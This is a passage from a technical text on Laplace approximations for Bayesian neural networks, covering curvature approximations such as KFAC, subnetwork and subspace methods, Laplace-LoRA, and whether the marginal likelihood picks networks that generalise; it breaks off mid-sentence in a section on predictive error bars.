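Kronecker-factored curvature, usually called KFAC, keeps correlations within a layer and drops those between layers. It exploits the way a layer's gradient is built. If a layer receives the input vector $a_n$ for example $n$, and $g_n$ is the gradient of the log probability with respect to the layer's outputs, the derivative for the weight from input $i$ to output $j$ is the product of entry $i$ of $a_n$ and entry $j$ of $g_n$. The layer's block of the Fisher matrix is then a sum of Kronecker products, in which every entry of one matrix multiplies a full copy of the other:

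$$F_{\text{layer}}=\sum_{n=1}^{N}\mathbb E\bigl[(a_na_n^{\top})\otimes(g_ng_n^{\top})\bigr]\;\approx\;N\,(C\otimes G).$$

The expectation is over labels drawn from the network's own predictions. $C$ is the average of $a_na_n^{\top}$ over the examples, and $G$ is the average of $g_ng_n^{\top}$. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its exact block would take 4 terabytes, while $C$ and $G$ have a million entries each and together take 8 megabytes.

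KFAC replaces an average of products with a product of averages. *Invariance Learning in Deep Neural Networks with Differentiable Laplace Approximations* (2022) points out that this is in general exact only for a single data point. With more data, it is exact if the products of a layer's inputs are uncorrelated with the products of its output gradients. Suppose a layer has one weight and there are two examples, with squared inputs 1 and 9. The exact curvature is $9+9=18$ if the squared gradients are 9 and 1, and $1+81=82$ if they are 1 and 9, but KFAC gives $2\times5\times5=50$ in both cases. In a classifier, confident predictions have small gradients, so if large activations tend to occur with confident predictions, KFAC will overstate the curvature and make the posterior too narrow.

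The inverse of $C\otimes G$ is $C^{-1}\otimes G^{-1}$, which needs only the two small inverses, but adding the prior's $\alpha I$ destroys the product form. *A Framework for Strategic Discovery of Credible Neural Network Surrogate Models* (2024) describes a workaround that adds part of the prior to each factor as damping. The product of the damped factors has extra positive terms besides $C\otimes G$ and $\alpha I$. If the factors have eigenvalues 10 and 0.1 in some direction and $\alpha=1$, the correct precision is $10\times0.1+1=2$, but damping gives $(10+1)(0.1+1)=12.1$, which makes the variance about six times too small. Computing the eigenvectors of the two factors avoids this error, because $\alpha$ can then be added directly to each product of eigenvalues.

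*Invariance Learning* (2022) judged KFAC the best compromise then known between performance and computation. *Scalable Bayesian Inference in the Era of Deep Learning* (2024) used it for ResNet-50, an image classifier with 25 million weights, whose full curvature matrix would take 2.5 petabytes to store. But KFAC ignores correlations between layers, which can matter a great deal. In the network with output $w_1w_2$, each weight is its own layer, so KFAC gives exactly the same wrong answers as the diagonal form.

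### The last layer, or a chosen subset

A program can also keep every correlation among a subset of the weights, usually those in the last layer, and hold the rest fixed. The output is then linear in the remaining weights, so for squared error the Gaussian approximation to their posterior is exact. A last layer with 1,000 inputs and one output needs a matrix of a million entries. The matrix grows with the number of outputs, and the last layer of ResNet-50, which has about 2 million weights, needs a structured approximation too.

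This leaves out uncertainty about the features that the earlier layers compute. If those layers map an unfamiliar input to the same features as a familiar one, both inputs get the same variance.

Raha, Khare and Patra (2026), in *Optimality of Sub-network Laplace Approximations*, studied which weights to keep when the program may choose any $m$ of them. They prove that every subset underestimates the average predictive variance of the full posterior, and that the gap can only shrink as the subset grows. The reason is that the variance can be written as a maximum over directions in weight space:

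$$j^{\top}A^{-1}j=\max_v\bigl(2\,j^{\top}v-v^{\top}Av\bigr).$$

Fixing some weights restricts $v$ to fewer directions, which cannot raise the maximum. Using a subset of the weights therefore never overstates the variance of an output, although the diagonal form can.

Raha and colleagues propose keeping the weights whose squared derivatives are largest on average. This reverses an existing rule, which keeps the weights with the smallest diagonal entries of $A$ on the reasoning that they are the most uncertain. A weight has a small diagonal entry because changing it barely affects the outputs on the training data, so it also barely affects predictions on similar inputs. If the weights are uncorrelated, a weight with average squared derivative $s$ contributes about $s/(N\beta s+\alpha)$ to the predictive variance. With $N=100$ and $\alpha=\beta=1$, this is 0.0099 for $s=1$ and 0.0001 for $s=0.0001$.

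They prove that, if the prior variances are equal and the correlations between weights follow a symmetric pattern, the largest-derivative rule gives the best subset of its size and the smallest-diagonal rule gives the worst, with probability tending to one as the amount of data grows. They also propose a greedy version for less regular correlations. It shortlists $2m$ weights by their derivatives, then repeatedly picks the one with the largest remaining diagonal entry and subtracts the curvature it shares with each of the others from their entries. In the $w_1w_2$ network, choosing $w_1$ reduces the entry for $w_2$ from 150 to 2, because the two weights have nearly the same effect.

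Raha and colleagues tested the rules by comparing the predictive standard deviation at each test point with that of the full posterior. Their networks included one with 98,801 weights that predicted the release years of songs and one with 1.73 million weights that classified small images into two groups. Both proposed rules came much closer to the full posterior than the smallest-diagonal rule did, and matched or beat the last layer at a similar number of weights. On the image networks, the greedy version's advantage grew with depth, from almost nothing at 20 layers to a clear gap at 110.

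The theorem averages over test inputs drawn from the same distribution as the training inputs, a limitation that matters for safety. Suppose an unusual input gives the weight with $s=0.0001$ a derivative of 1. The training data have left this weight's variance near the prior's value, so it contributes 0.99 to the variance of that prediction, a hundred times as much as the well-determined weight. A subset chosen by derivatives on the training data would leave it out. The rule can also use derivatives from other reference data, but this helps only if somebody has collected unusual inputs in advance.

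### A few directions through all the weights

A subspace method keeps combinations of weights instead of individual ones. It finds and stores the $d$ eigenvectors of the data curvature with the largest eigenvalues, each of length $k$.

A method that keeps only the leading eigenvectors can give the remaining directions either their prior variance, which makes the posterior too wide, or zero variance, which makes it too narrow. For the four eigenvalues 100, 10, 1 and 0.01 from the discussion of the evidence, with $\alpha=1$, the posterior variances are 0.010, 0.091, 0.50 and 0.99. If the method keeps the first two eigenvectors, giving the other two directions their prior variance of 1 ignores some information from the data, while giving them zero variance discards nearly all the uncertainty.

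Edeling and Coveney (2026), in *Scalable AI Uncertainty Quantification via Generalized Laplace Active Subspaces*, set the variance outside the subspace to zero and ran into this difficulty. They fitted a network of 2,701 weights to a curve made of two sine waves, with noise of standard deviation 0.1, and added directions until the 90% intervals contained 90% of the held-out points. This took 31 directions with 50 training points. With 1,000 training points it took 43, and the predictions became worse. They then divided the data curvature by the number of examples, after which two directions were enough for either amount of data. On 1,030 samples of concrete, a network with about a million weights needed three directions with this change, whereas the standard posterior with 50 directions covered only about 60% of the held-out points.

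I doubt that these figures count against the standard posterior. The intervals come from the spread of the network's outputs and include no term for noise in the targets, but they are tested on whether they contain noisy measurements. An interval for the underlying curve should narrow as data accumulate and eventually miss most of the measurements. If the fitted curve were perfect, an interval of ±0.2 from the known noise alone would cover about 95% of them.

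Dividing by $N$ also gives a thousand examples the weight of one average example, so the spread no longer measures how much remains uncertain given the data. A test on a network that writes molecules as strings of characters suggests that rescaling can also make the output worse. The original network produced 8,692 valid molecules out of 10,000. With three directions, the standard posterior produced 8,732 and the rescaled one 4,435. The rescaled method is better understood as a way to tune interval widths on held-out data, which may still be useful.

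### Solvers that never form the matrix

The product of $A$ with a vector $v$ takes far less memory than $A$ itself:

$$Av=\beta J^{\top}(Jv)+\alpha v.$$

A forward pass that also propagates derivatives gives $Jv$, the change in every training output when the weights move along $v$. Backpropagation then multiplies $Jv$ by $J^{\top}$. The program stores a few vectors of length $k$ and makes one pass through the training data for each product $J^{\top}Jv$.

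Such products are enough for all three quantities. The conjugate gradient method uses repeated products to solve $Au=j$, and the variance of one output is then $j^{\top}u$. For the determinant, *Gradients of Functions of Large Matrices* (Krämer, Moreno-Muñoz and colleagues, 2024) combines random probes with the Lanczos iteration. Each entry of a probe $v$ is randomly $+1$ or $-1$, and the average of $v^{\top}(\log A)v$ over many probes is $\log\det A$. In the $w_1w_2$ example, the probe $(1,1)$ gives 11.4 and $(1,-1)$ gives 0, and their average of 5.7 is the logarithm of 299. Lanczos approximates $\log A$ by compressing $A$ to a small matrix with one row per product, and rarely needs more than a few hundred or thousand rows. The paper also shows how to differentiate the result efficiently, so that a program can maximise the evidence by following its gradient.

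These methods keep all the correlations. Their errors come from using too few probes or stopping the iteration too soon, and stopping too soon can be hard to notice. Edeling and Coveney, who also use Lanczos, calculated the leading direction on different samples of the data. The directions from nearly all the larger samples agreed, but one was almost perpendicular to the rest, probably because the iteration had not converged.

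Conjugate gradients need a new solution for every output at every new input. Antorán, Padhy and colleagues (2022), in *Sampling-based inference for large linear models, with application to linearised Laplace*, instead draw whole settings of the weights from the posterior and reuse them. The program draws a noise vector $\varepsilon$ with variance $1/\beta$ for each target and a vector $u$ from the prior, and finds the $z$ that minimises

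$$\tfrac{\beta}{2}\lVert\varepsilon-Jz\rVert^2+\tfrac{\alpha}{2}\lVert z-u\rVert^2.$$

The minimum is at $z=A^{-1}(\beta J^{\top}\varepsilon+\alpha u)$. The random vector in brackets has covariance $A$, so $z$ has covariance $A^{-1}AA^{-1}=A^{-1}$, and $w_{MP}+z$ is an exact draw from the Gaussian posterior. An ordinary optimiser can find this minimum. Fifty draws are enough to estimate a variance to within about 20%. The average of $\beta\lVert Jz\rVert^2$ over the draws estimates $\gamma$.

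With few training examples there is also an exact solution. A standard identity moves the inversion from weights to examples:

$$j^{\top}A^{-1}j=\frac1\alpha\Bigl[\,j^{\top}j-(Jj)^{\top}\bigl(JJ^{\top}+\tfrac{\alpha}{\beta}I\bigr)^{-1}Jj\,\Bigr].$$

The matrix $JJ^{\top}$ has one row per target, so storing it for 10,000 examples with one output each takes 400 megabytes, regardless of the number of weights. For a classifier, it has one row per class score for each example, so 60,000 images with ten classes would need 1.4 terabytes.

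### A posterior over adapters

Language models have so many weights that even 50 full-length vectors take a lot of memory. In *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models*, Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2023) avoid this with Laplace-LoRA, which puts the Gaussian over the low-rank adapters alone.

An adapter adds the product $B_rA_r$ of two thin matrices to a frozen weight matrix $W_0$, so the layer's output for an input $a$ becomes $W_0a+B_rA_ra$. If $W_0$ is $4{,}096\times4{,}096$ and the adapter has rank 8, $A_r$ is $8\times4{,}096$ and $B_r$ is $4{,}096\times8$. Together they have 65,536 weights, compared with 16.8 million in $W_0$. For Llama 2 with 7 billion weights, the adapters had about 6 million weights in total.

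A full matrix for these weights would still take 144 terabytes, so Yang and colleagues use KFAC and treat $A_r$ and $B_r$ as two separate layers. Each layer has one Kronecker factor that is only $8\times8$ and another that is $4{,}096\times4{,}096$, as large as the frozen matrix. To avoid storing the whole large factor, they build a low-rank version of it batch by batch.

The rest follows the usual Laplace procedure:

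1. Fine-tune the adapters in the ordinary way.
2. Pass through the training data once more to collect the Kronecker factors.
3. Choose the prior precision by maximising the evidence.
4. For a new question, linearise the model in the adapter weights, which gives a Gaussian over the scores of the possible answers.
5. Draw scores from that Gaussian, turn each draw into probabilities and average them.

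The first step is unchanged, so the method works on adapters that are already trained, but the Gaussian may not be centred on a peak of the posterior. Fine-tuning may have used a different weight decay from the one later chosen by maximising the evidence.

Separate blocks for $A_r$ and $B_r$ cannot represent correlations between the two matrices. The toy network with output $w_1w_2$ is the smallest possible adapter, with one weight in each matrix. Doubling one weight and halving the other leaves the output unchanged, which creates a correlation between them.

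The more serious omission is that the frozen weights have no uncertainty. *Training-Free Bayesianization for Low-Rank Adapters of Large Language Models* (2024) makes a related point about a method that treats only $A_r$ as uncertain: its posterior over the full weight matrix is a degenerate Gaussian, with zero variance in most directions. Laplace-LoRA lets both adapter matrices vary, but to first order their variation still covers only 0.4% of the directions in each adapted weight matrix. The adapter posterior treats the frozen weights as certain even if the original model learned something false or was trained on a fact only once or twice. The predictive variance may still rise on an unfamiliar question, because the adapters receive unfamiliar activations, but its size then depends on the prior over the adapters, not on how well the pretraining data determined the answer.

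Yang and colleagues defend the restriction by arguing that pretraining uses so much data that a Bayesian treatment would add little, whereas fine-tuning sets are small and fine-tuned models are overconfident. This argument is reasonable for what the model learns from fine-tuning but weaker for rare facts, since even a huge data set can contain very little about any one of them.

*Bayesian Entropy-based Reordering for Calibrated Diffusion Language Models* attaches adapters without training them. $B_r$ starts at zero, so the model's central prediction doesn't change, and changing $A_r$ alone has no effect. The data therefore provide no curvature for $A_r$, which keeps its prior variance. The method runs the actual network with sampled weights, so $A_r$ affects the predictions whenever the sampled $B_r$ is nonzero. Part of the spread in the predictions therefore reflects only the chosen prior.

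The table compares the storage for a network with ten layers of 1,000 by 1,000 weights, followed by a single output. The full matrix would take about 400 terabytes.

| Method | Stored | Size | Correlations lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagonal | One number per weight | 40 MB | All |
| Kronecker factors | Two matrices per layer | 84 MB | Between layers, and any within a layer that do not fit the product form |
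| Last layer | Full matrix for 1,000 weights | 4 MB | All involving earlier layers, which have no variance |
| Subset of 1,000 weights | Full matrix for the subset | 4 MB | All involving other weights, which have no variance |
| Subspace of 50 directions | 50 vectors | 2 GB | All outside the subspace |
| Conjugate gradients | A few vectors | About 200 MB | None, apart from solver error |
| 50 posterior samples | 50 vectors | 2 GB | None, apart from sampling and solver error |
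| Rank-8 adapters, with large factors at rank 10 | Thin factors for each adapter | Under 1 MB | Between adapter matrices, and all involving frozen weights, which have no variance |

### Choosing the prior precision on a smaller network

All these posteriors still depend on the prior precision. Choosing it usually means building the posterior for many candidate values, which can be the slowest part of the calculation. *σ Transfer* (Bergna, Ruiz Mazo and colleagues, 2026) proposes choosing it on a narrow network and reusing the value on a wide one.

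The same prior precision $\alpha$ normally implies different prior beliefs about the output at different widths. If the last layer sums $n$ features of similar size, and each weight has prior variance $1/\alpha$, the output has a prior variance proportional to $n/\alpha$. A network 32 times as wide then needs a prior precision 32 times as large to keep the same prior variance at its output. σ Transfer builds this correction into the prior, with a separate factor for each group of weights. It trains both networks under the Maximal Update Parametrization (μP), which adjusts the initial weights and learning rates so that networks of different widths learn in similar ways. For a certain class of networks, Bergna and colleagues prove that the prior over outputs approaches a fixed limit as the width grows. The posterior variances and the value of $\alpha$ with the lowest validation loss then converge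 too. The proof needs an extra condition if $\alpha$ is chosen using the evidence, because the evidence also depends on the size of the trained weights.

The error was measured on handwritten digits by comparing networks of width 128 and 4,096, each with a posterior over the last layer. With μP and the ordinary prior, the best precisions at the two widths differed by a factor of $2^{4.75}$, close to the $2^5$ that the simple argument predicts. The factor was $2^{1.75}$ with standard training and the ordinary prior, and only $2^{0.25}$ with σ Transfer. Using the narrow network's best precision in the wide network raised the wide network's loss by 0.098 nats per image under standard training and by 0.002 under σ Transfer.

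The language-model results are similar but less pronounced. In a series of small GPT models, moving from width 128 to 2,048 raised the average loss by 0.013 under standard training and 0.0014 under σ Transfer. On seven of ten tasks, the selected precision was the same for public models with 1 billion and 7 billion weights. These tests also covered only the last layer. The method worked less well in a test with a full posterior over all the weights of a small letter classifier, where the transferred value raised the loss by 0.078.

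The headline speedup of about 5,000 on the digits compares a search that took 1.5 seconds on the narrow network with one that took 7,560 seconds on the wide one. It leaves out the time to compute the posterior that the wide network still needs. Bergna and colleagues note that, with 61 candidate values, this limits the overall saving to roughly 61-fold. Much of that saving is possible without a second network. Under the ordinary prior, changing $\alpha$ only shifts the eigenvalues of $A$, so a program can compute them once and test all 61 values with little extra work. On the public language models, the search for a typical task took 9 seconds on the larger model and 4 on the smaller, a saving too small to justify the extra effort. Transfer would matter more for a posterior over all the weights of a large model, where even one eigenvalue calculation is infeasible, but Bergna and colleagues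 have not tested it there.

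## Whether the evidence picks networks that generalise

The evidence measures how probable a model is, given the training data and the other models under consideration. But people who train networks usually want to know which network will make the smallest errors on new data. Using the evidence to choose one assumes that, among models fitted to the same data, higher evidence goes with lower test error. This assumption can fail even if the evidence is computed exactly.

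In 1991 MacKay called the correlation between the evidence and generalisation error "surprisingly good", but added that nobody had yet established a theoretical connection between them.

### The robot arm

MacKay's main test, in *A Practical Bayesian Framework for Backpropagation Networks*, used a simulated robot arm. Each network had to predict the two coordinates of the arm's hand from its two joint angles. MacKay trained about 100 networks of different sizes on the same 200 noisy examples and compared the evidence for each with its error on separate test data. The networks that fitted the training data best did not have the lowest test errors. The evidence peaked at 10 to 12 hidden units, or 52 to 62 weights.

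At first all the weights shared one prior precision, and the evidence was a poor guide to test error. MacKay took this as a sign that an assumption was wrong. A single prior precision is hard to justify because the sizes of the weights depend on the units of the data. If someone records the joint angles in degrees instead of radians, the same function needs input weights 57 times smaller, while the other weights keep their sizes. A shared prior precision therefore implies different beliefs about the function depending on the units.

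MacKay then used three constants, one for the weights from the inputs, one for the biases of the hidden units, and one for the weights and biases of the outputs. This prior had higher evidence than the first, and the evidence now closely tracked test error. (His later entry in the energy contest went further and gave each input its own decay constant.)

MacKay could use the evidence to identify the better prior, but only after he had thought of it. Evidence values have no absolute scale, so while he had only one prior he couldn't tell from its evidence that it was a poor one. He learned that from the test data, which the method was supposed to make unnecessary.

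The evidence also stopped matching test error for networks with fewer than about three data points per weight, where the Gaussian approximation becomes poor. With 200 examples of two coordinates each, a network reaches that limit at about 13 hidden units if each example counts as one data point, or about 26 if it counts as two. Most modern networks have far fewer data points per weight than this limit.

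### Fat in minced pork

In *Bayesian Backprop in Action*, Thodberg repeated the test on real measurements at the Danish Meat Research Institute. A spectrometer recorded how much light each sample of minced pork absorbed at 100 wavelengths, and a network estimated the sample's fat content. Its inputs were the first ten principal components, the ten combinations of absorbances that varied most between samples. The networks had between one and eight hidden units and, like MacKay's, three decay constants. Their log evidence ranged over about 60 nats, and networks with higher evidence generally had lower test errors.

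Thodberg averaged the predictions of the 12 networks that had three hidden units and a log evidence above −270, giving each equal weight. He considered the log evidence too inaccurate, because of the Gaussian approximation, to identify the single best network. If he had weighted networks by their evidence, a difference of 5 nats, which could easily be an error, would have given one network 148 times the weight of another. The committee's error was 6% lower than the average error of its members and 21% lower than that of a network trained with early stopping.

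Averaging predictions can never give a larger root-mean-square error than the members' average, so the 6% is not evidence that the selection worked. The two figures imply that the members' average error was about 16% below that of early stopping. Better weight decay and discarding networks with low evidence may each explain part of that difference, but the comparison does not separate their effects.

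A second experiment tested the evidence on a decision about architecture. Thodberg removed connections from networks with six hidden units, a procedure called pruning. The data had determined which connections to remove, so he added an Occam factor for that choice. If a fraction $\phi$ of $m$ possible connections remains, the factor changes the log evidence by

$$m\bigl[\phi\log\phi+(1-\phi)\log(1-\phi)\bigr].$$

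Ten inputs and six hidden units have 60 connections between them, and removing half incurs a penalty of 42 nats. Pruning is worthwhile only if it gains at least that much elsewhere. On the pork data, pruning slightly lowered the evidence and slightly increased the test error. On artificial data from a sparsely connected network, the evidence was higher for the pruned networks, which was again correct.

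### What each effective parameter costs

MacKay also compared the evidence with formulas designed to predict test error. One was John Moody's generalised prediction error, which adds a penalty to the training error for each effective parameter. Multiplied by $\beta N$ to put it on the same scale as the log evidence, it is

$$\beta E_D+\gamma.$$

The negative log evidence has a similar form if $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are at their best values and the large eigenvalues of the data curvature grow in proportion to $N/\gamma$:

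$$\beta E_D+\tfrac12\gamma\Bigl(\log\frac N\gamma+1\Bigr).$$

The penalty for each effective parameter is thus 1 nat in Moody's formula, regardless of the number of data points. In the evidence, it is about 1.2 nats with four data points per effective parameter and 3.5 nats with 400. With plentiful data, an extra hidden unit may therefore reduce the predicted test error but still lower the evidence.

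Moody's formula is not necessarily the better guide, because its derivation assumes that test inputs coincide with training inputs. MacKay notes that this assumption fails for very flexible models, which can behave wildly between the training points. The evidence scales in the same way as a formula from structural risk minimisation, a theory of generalisation in classifiers. That formula has two constants that researchers fit to experiments. It matches the evidence when the constants are ½ and 1, and Isabelle Guyon, one of the researchers who used it, told MacKay that the fitted values were close to these. This agreement is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that the evidence ranks networks correctly, because it concerns only how a penalty grows.

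### Larger networks and an objection

In 2021 Immer and colleagues revived MacKay's programme and applied it to much larger networks. They used a scalable Laplace approximation of the evidence to set hyperparameters such as weight decay automatically and to predict which architectures would generalise best. *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization* (Lotfi, Izmailov and colleagues, 2022) argues that the Laplace evidence is poorly suited to both tasks in modern deep learning, and reports that it can be negatively correlated with the generalisation performance of trained architectures.

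Their main argument does not depend on errors in the approximation. The evidence is the probability that a model would have produced the training data before it learned anything from them. Test error depends on what the model predicts after learning. The difference is visible when the evidence is written as a product over the training examples $D_1,\dots,D_N$:

$$P(D\mid\mathcal H)=\prod_{n=1}^{N}P(D_n\mid D_1,\dots,D_{n-1},\mathcal H).$$

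Each factor in the evidence is the probability the model gives to one example, given all the earlier ones. The first few factors come from a model fitted to almost no data, and they count as much as the last few. A model with a very vague prior that learns quickly can therefore have low evidence and still make good predictions.

A simple case shows how large the effect can be. Suppose that 100 measurements with noise of variance 1 have an average of 0.3. One model fixes the true mean at zero, and the other gives it a Gaussian prior with a standard deviation of 100. The evidence is 11 times higher for the first model. Yet the flexible model's estimate is almost exactly 0.3, so it predicts better if the true mean is above 0.15, which is one and a half standard errors below the measured average.

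The flexible model has lower evidence because of its first prediction. If the first measurement is 0.3, the flexible model gives it a density of 0.004, compared with 0.38 for the other model. The other 99 measurements together favour the flexible model by almost nine to one, which is not enough to make up for the first. The example also illustrates why Lotfi and colleagues reject a suggestion by Lyle and colleagues (2020) that models which train faster have higher evidence. The flexible model learns most of what it needs from one measurement but still has the lower evidence.

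The example is not quite a fair test of MacKay's method, which would not leave the prior so wide. Choosing the prior's width by maximising the evidence gives a standard deviation of about 0.28, and the flexible model's evidence is then 18 times the other model's. But a network has far more weights than prior precisions, so a width that suits most weights can be too narrow for a few important ones. Lotfi and colleagues describe how the chosen prior can effectively exclude the best solution, so that the network underfits.

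Using more constants brings the opposite danger, overfitting. If every weight has its own prior mean and variance, and a program maximises the evidence over all of them, the evidence is highest when the priors are infinitely narrow spikes at the weights that best fit the training data. The Occam factor then imposes no penalty, and the evidence equals the highest likelihood the network can reach, so maximising the evidence leads to the same overfitting as maximising the likelihood. There is little room for this with MacKay's three constants, but there could be much more with thousands.

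Lotfi and colleagues still consider the evidence the right tool for comparing fixed hypotheses, such as rival explanations of the irregularities in Mercury's orbit. General relativity allows few orbits other than the one observed, and Jefferys and Berger calculated in 1991 that its evidence was well above that of the alternatives. This comparison did not require asking how well each theory would predict after its parameters had been fitted to the orbit. Lotfi and colleagues also say the evidence works well in practice, especially in Gaussian-process regression, where it often sets hyperparameters better than cross-validation. It can also recover constraints that minimising training error would never select, such as the true number of dimensions of noisy data that lie near a flat subspace.

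Germain and colleagues (2016) supplied a limited form of the theoretical connection that MacKay lacked. They derived upper bounds on test error, called PAC-Bayes bounds, that are closely tied to the evidence. Lotfi and colleagues accept the connection but deny that it justifies choosing models by evidence. An upper bound only limits how large the error can be, so the model with the higher bound may still have the lower error.

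I think the objection is correct about ranking architectures, and MacKay's distinction between probability and generalisation already allowed for it. It matters less when the evidence is used to set a few constants within one network, because the alternatives differ only in those constants, and a moderate error in the prior precision often has little effect on the predictions.

### Leaving out the first predictions

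Lotfi and colleagues propose the conditional marginal likelihood, which omits the early factors from the product. A program first lets the model learn from $m$ examples and then scores its predictions of the rest:

$$\log P(D_{m+1},\dots,D_N\mid D_1,\dots,D_m,\mathcal H)=\log P(D\mid\mathcal H)-\log P(D_1,\dots,D_m\mid\mathcal H).$$

With $m=0$ this is the ordinary log evidence, and with $m=N-1$ it scores a single prediction by an almost fully trained model. For the 100 measurements, leaving out only the first changes the odds from 11 to one against the flexible model to almost nine to one in its favour.

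This score reportedly follows generalisation more closely than the evidence does across a range of data set sizes. It gave particularly promising results in deep kernel learning, which feeds a network's outputs into a Gaussian process. It can take less computation than cross-validation and can be used to set thousands of hyperparameters.

They call the conditional evidence only a partial remedy. The ordinary evidence is the same for any order of the examples, but the conditional version depends on which ones come first, so a careful calculation has to average over several orders. It also loses some of the advantage that MacKay claimed for the evidence, because the first $m$ examples no longer contribute to the comparison. This is similar to using a validation set, although the model continues to learn from each example after predicting it.

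### The same function with different evidence

Lotfi's objection would apply even if the evidence were calculated exactly. The Laplace approximation causes a separate problem in ReLU networks. A ReLU unit outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise, so multiplying its input by 10 multiplies its output by 10. Multiplying all the weights into a unit by 10, including its bias, and dividing the weights out of it by 10 therefore leaves the network's function unchanged. The exact evidence averages over every setting of the weights, so it doesn't depend on which of these versions training finds. The Laplace approximation is calculated around the version that training found, so its value changes from one version to another.

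Pal and Rai (2026), in *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks*, show that the evidence can differ between networks that compute the same function. Their example has two weights, $a$ and $c$, and output $c\,\mathrm{ReLU}(ax)$. All the inputs are positive, and the sum of their squares, multiplied by $\beta$, is 100. With $a=c=1$, the evidence is highest at a prior precision of 0.50. With $a=10$ and $c=0.1$, the network computes the same function, but the best prior precision drops to 0.010 and the evidence is 50 times lower.

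This happens because multiplying a weight by 10 divides the derivative of the output with respect to it by 10, and so divides its data curvature in $A=\beta J^{\top}J+\alpha I$ by 100. The prior precision $\alpha$ stays the same for all the weights, so the ratio of data curvature to prior precision changes. This ratio determines both the Occam factor and $\gamma$. The sum of the squared weights changes too.

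Scaling a ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias up and its outgoing weights down by the same factor leaves the network's output unchanged, so a ReLU network has a continuous range of equivalent weight settings. MacKay's robot-arm networks used tanh units, which lack this symmetry. Their equivalent peaks are separate copies, so he could correct for them by counting them.

Weight decay should prevent much of the problem. For a fixed product $ac$, the sum $a^2+c^2$ is smallest when the two weights have equal magnitude, so every minimum of the full objective $M$ is balanced. The version with $a=10$ fits the data equally well, but it is not a minimum of $M$, and the Laplace approximation assumes a minimum. However, people often stop training early, or fit a Gaussian to a network that someone else trained without weight decay.

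### Balancing the network first

Pal and Rai's repair is to rescale the network to a standard version before fitting the Gaussian. For each hidden unit, let $s$ be the length of the vector of incoming weights, including the bias, and $t$ the length of the vector of outgoing weights. Rescaling the unit changes $s$ and $t$ but not their product. The method chooses the version in which

$$s^{1-g}=t^{\,g}$$

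for every hidden unit, where $g$ is a number between 0 and 1. (Pal and Rai call it $\gamma$, but it has nothing to do with the effective number of parameters.) At $g=0$ the incoming weights have length 1, at $g=1$ the outgoing weights do, and at $g=0.5$ the two lengths are equal. Adjusting one unit disturbs its neighbours in the next layer, so the program sweeps through the network until the changes become negligible. This took at most 200 sweeps in their experiments, though they have no proof that it converges for every $g$.

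All rescaled copies of a network reduce to the same standard version, so they have the same evidence. Different values of $g$ still give different priors, and the program picks the value with the highest evidence.

They tested this on a network with two hidden layers that classified small pictures of clothing from Fashion-MNIST. They made 20 randomly rescaled copies of the network, all with the same outputs, and fitted a Gaussian with diagonal curvature to each. Without the repair, the selected prior precisions differed by a factor of up to 4.1, and the log evidence varied by 34,700 nats. For at least one image and class, the predicted probabilities from two copies differed by 0.26. With the repair, the log evidence varied by less than 0.02 nats and the probabilities by about one millionth.

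| Version of the network | Log evidence | Loss per test image, in nats |
|---|---|---|
| Random rescaling, average of 20 | −88,000 | 0.3906 |
| Standard version, $g=0$ | −47,200 | 0.3646 |
| $g=0.25$ | −47,000 | 0.3644 |
| $g=0.5$ | −49,500 | 0.3672 |
| $g=0.75$ | −54,200 | 0.3723 |
| $g=1$ | −59,400 | 0.3776 |

The evidence ranks the five values of $g$ in the same order as the test loss. This is a modest success for the evidence, since it involved choosing a prior for a single trained network and the two best losses are almost identical.

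Ordinary training would rarely unbalance a network as severely as random rescaling does. The average sum of squared weights was 2,769 in the rescaled copies, compared with 134 in the balanced version. But the repair also helped three separately trained convolutional networks on the CIFAR-10 image set, where Pal and Rai used Kronecker-factored curvature. The loss fell from 0.877 to 0.734, while accuracy stayed at about 77%. This suggests that training can leave a network unbalanced enough to increase its loss.

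### Normalisation layers

Many image networks contain batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's activations to a standard spread. Multiplying only the weights just before such a layer by 10 therefore does not change the network's output. Weight decay can then make those weights ever smaller without affecting the fit, so $M$ has no minimum at which to centre a Gaussian. Their final size depends on the optimiser and on when training stops.

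As Pal and Rai recount, Antorán and colleagues showed in 2022 that this undermines the interpretation of the evidence as a ratio of posterior to prior volume. They proposed a neural g-prior, which accounts for large differences in the size of the network's derivatives. In statistics, a g-prior makes the prior precision proportional to the data curvature. If rescaling divides a weight's curvature by 100, it also divides the prior precision by 100, so the Occam factor stays the same.

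MacKay's separate constants also help here. If a normalised layer has its own prior precision, multiplying all its weights by 10 makes the best precision 100 times smaller and leaves the maximum evidence unchanged. However, one constant per layer cannot cancel the rescaling in Pal and Rai's random test, which rescaled each unit by a different factor.

For ResNets, a family of deep image networks with batch normalisation, Pal and Rai balanced only the connection to the last layer and fitted the Gaussian there. The trained networks were already close to balanced, so balancing did not improve predictions. On ResNet-50, the test loss was 0.7592 without balancing and 0.7593 with it at $g=0.25$. Without balancing, random rescaling raised the loss to 1.036.

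### When rescaling changes the winner

Pal and Rai also compared two fully connected networks on CIFAR-10, with hidden layers of 64 and 128 units. After balancing, the log evidence was 12,400 nats higher for the narrower network. They then rescaled both networks at random without changing any prediction. When they rescaled both equally strongly, the narrower network almost always still had the higher evidence, and the gap grew to as much as 53,700 nats. When they rescaled the wider network only slightly, it had the higher evidence in 20% of comparisons if they rescaled the narrower one moderately, and in all of them if they rescaled the narrower one strongly.

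Balancing makes the ranking consistent but not necessarily correct. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, and the first layer of the narrower network alone has almost 200,000 weights, so there is at most about a quarter of an image per weight. MacKay's match between evidence and test error broke down at about twelve times that ratio. Curvature approximations also introduce errors in the determinant that accumulate over all those weights, so even a gap of thousands of nats can't replace comparing the two networks on held-out images.

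## From uncertain weights to uncertain predictions

There are two main ways to turn a Gaussian over the weights into a prediction. A program can draw weights from the Gaussian and run the original network with each draw, or replace the network with its linearised version and calculate the spread of the outputs directly. Both methods use the same most probable weights and covariance matrix, but on one image benchmark the accuracy was 22% with sampled weights and 81% with linearised prediction.

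### Error bars for regression

The linearised network has the output $f(x;w_{MP})+j(x)^{\top}\Delta w$, where $j(x)$ is the gradient of the output with respect to the weights and $\Delta w$ has covariance $A^{-1}$. A weighted sum of Gaussian variables is Gaussian too, so the output has mean $f(x;w_{MP})$ and variance $j(x)^{\top}A^{-1}j(x)$. A new measurement also contains independent noise of variance $1/\beta$, which gives

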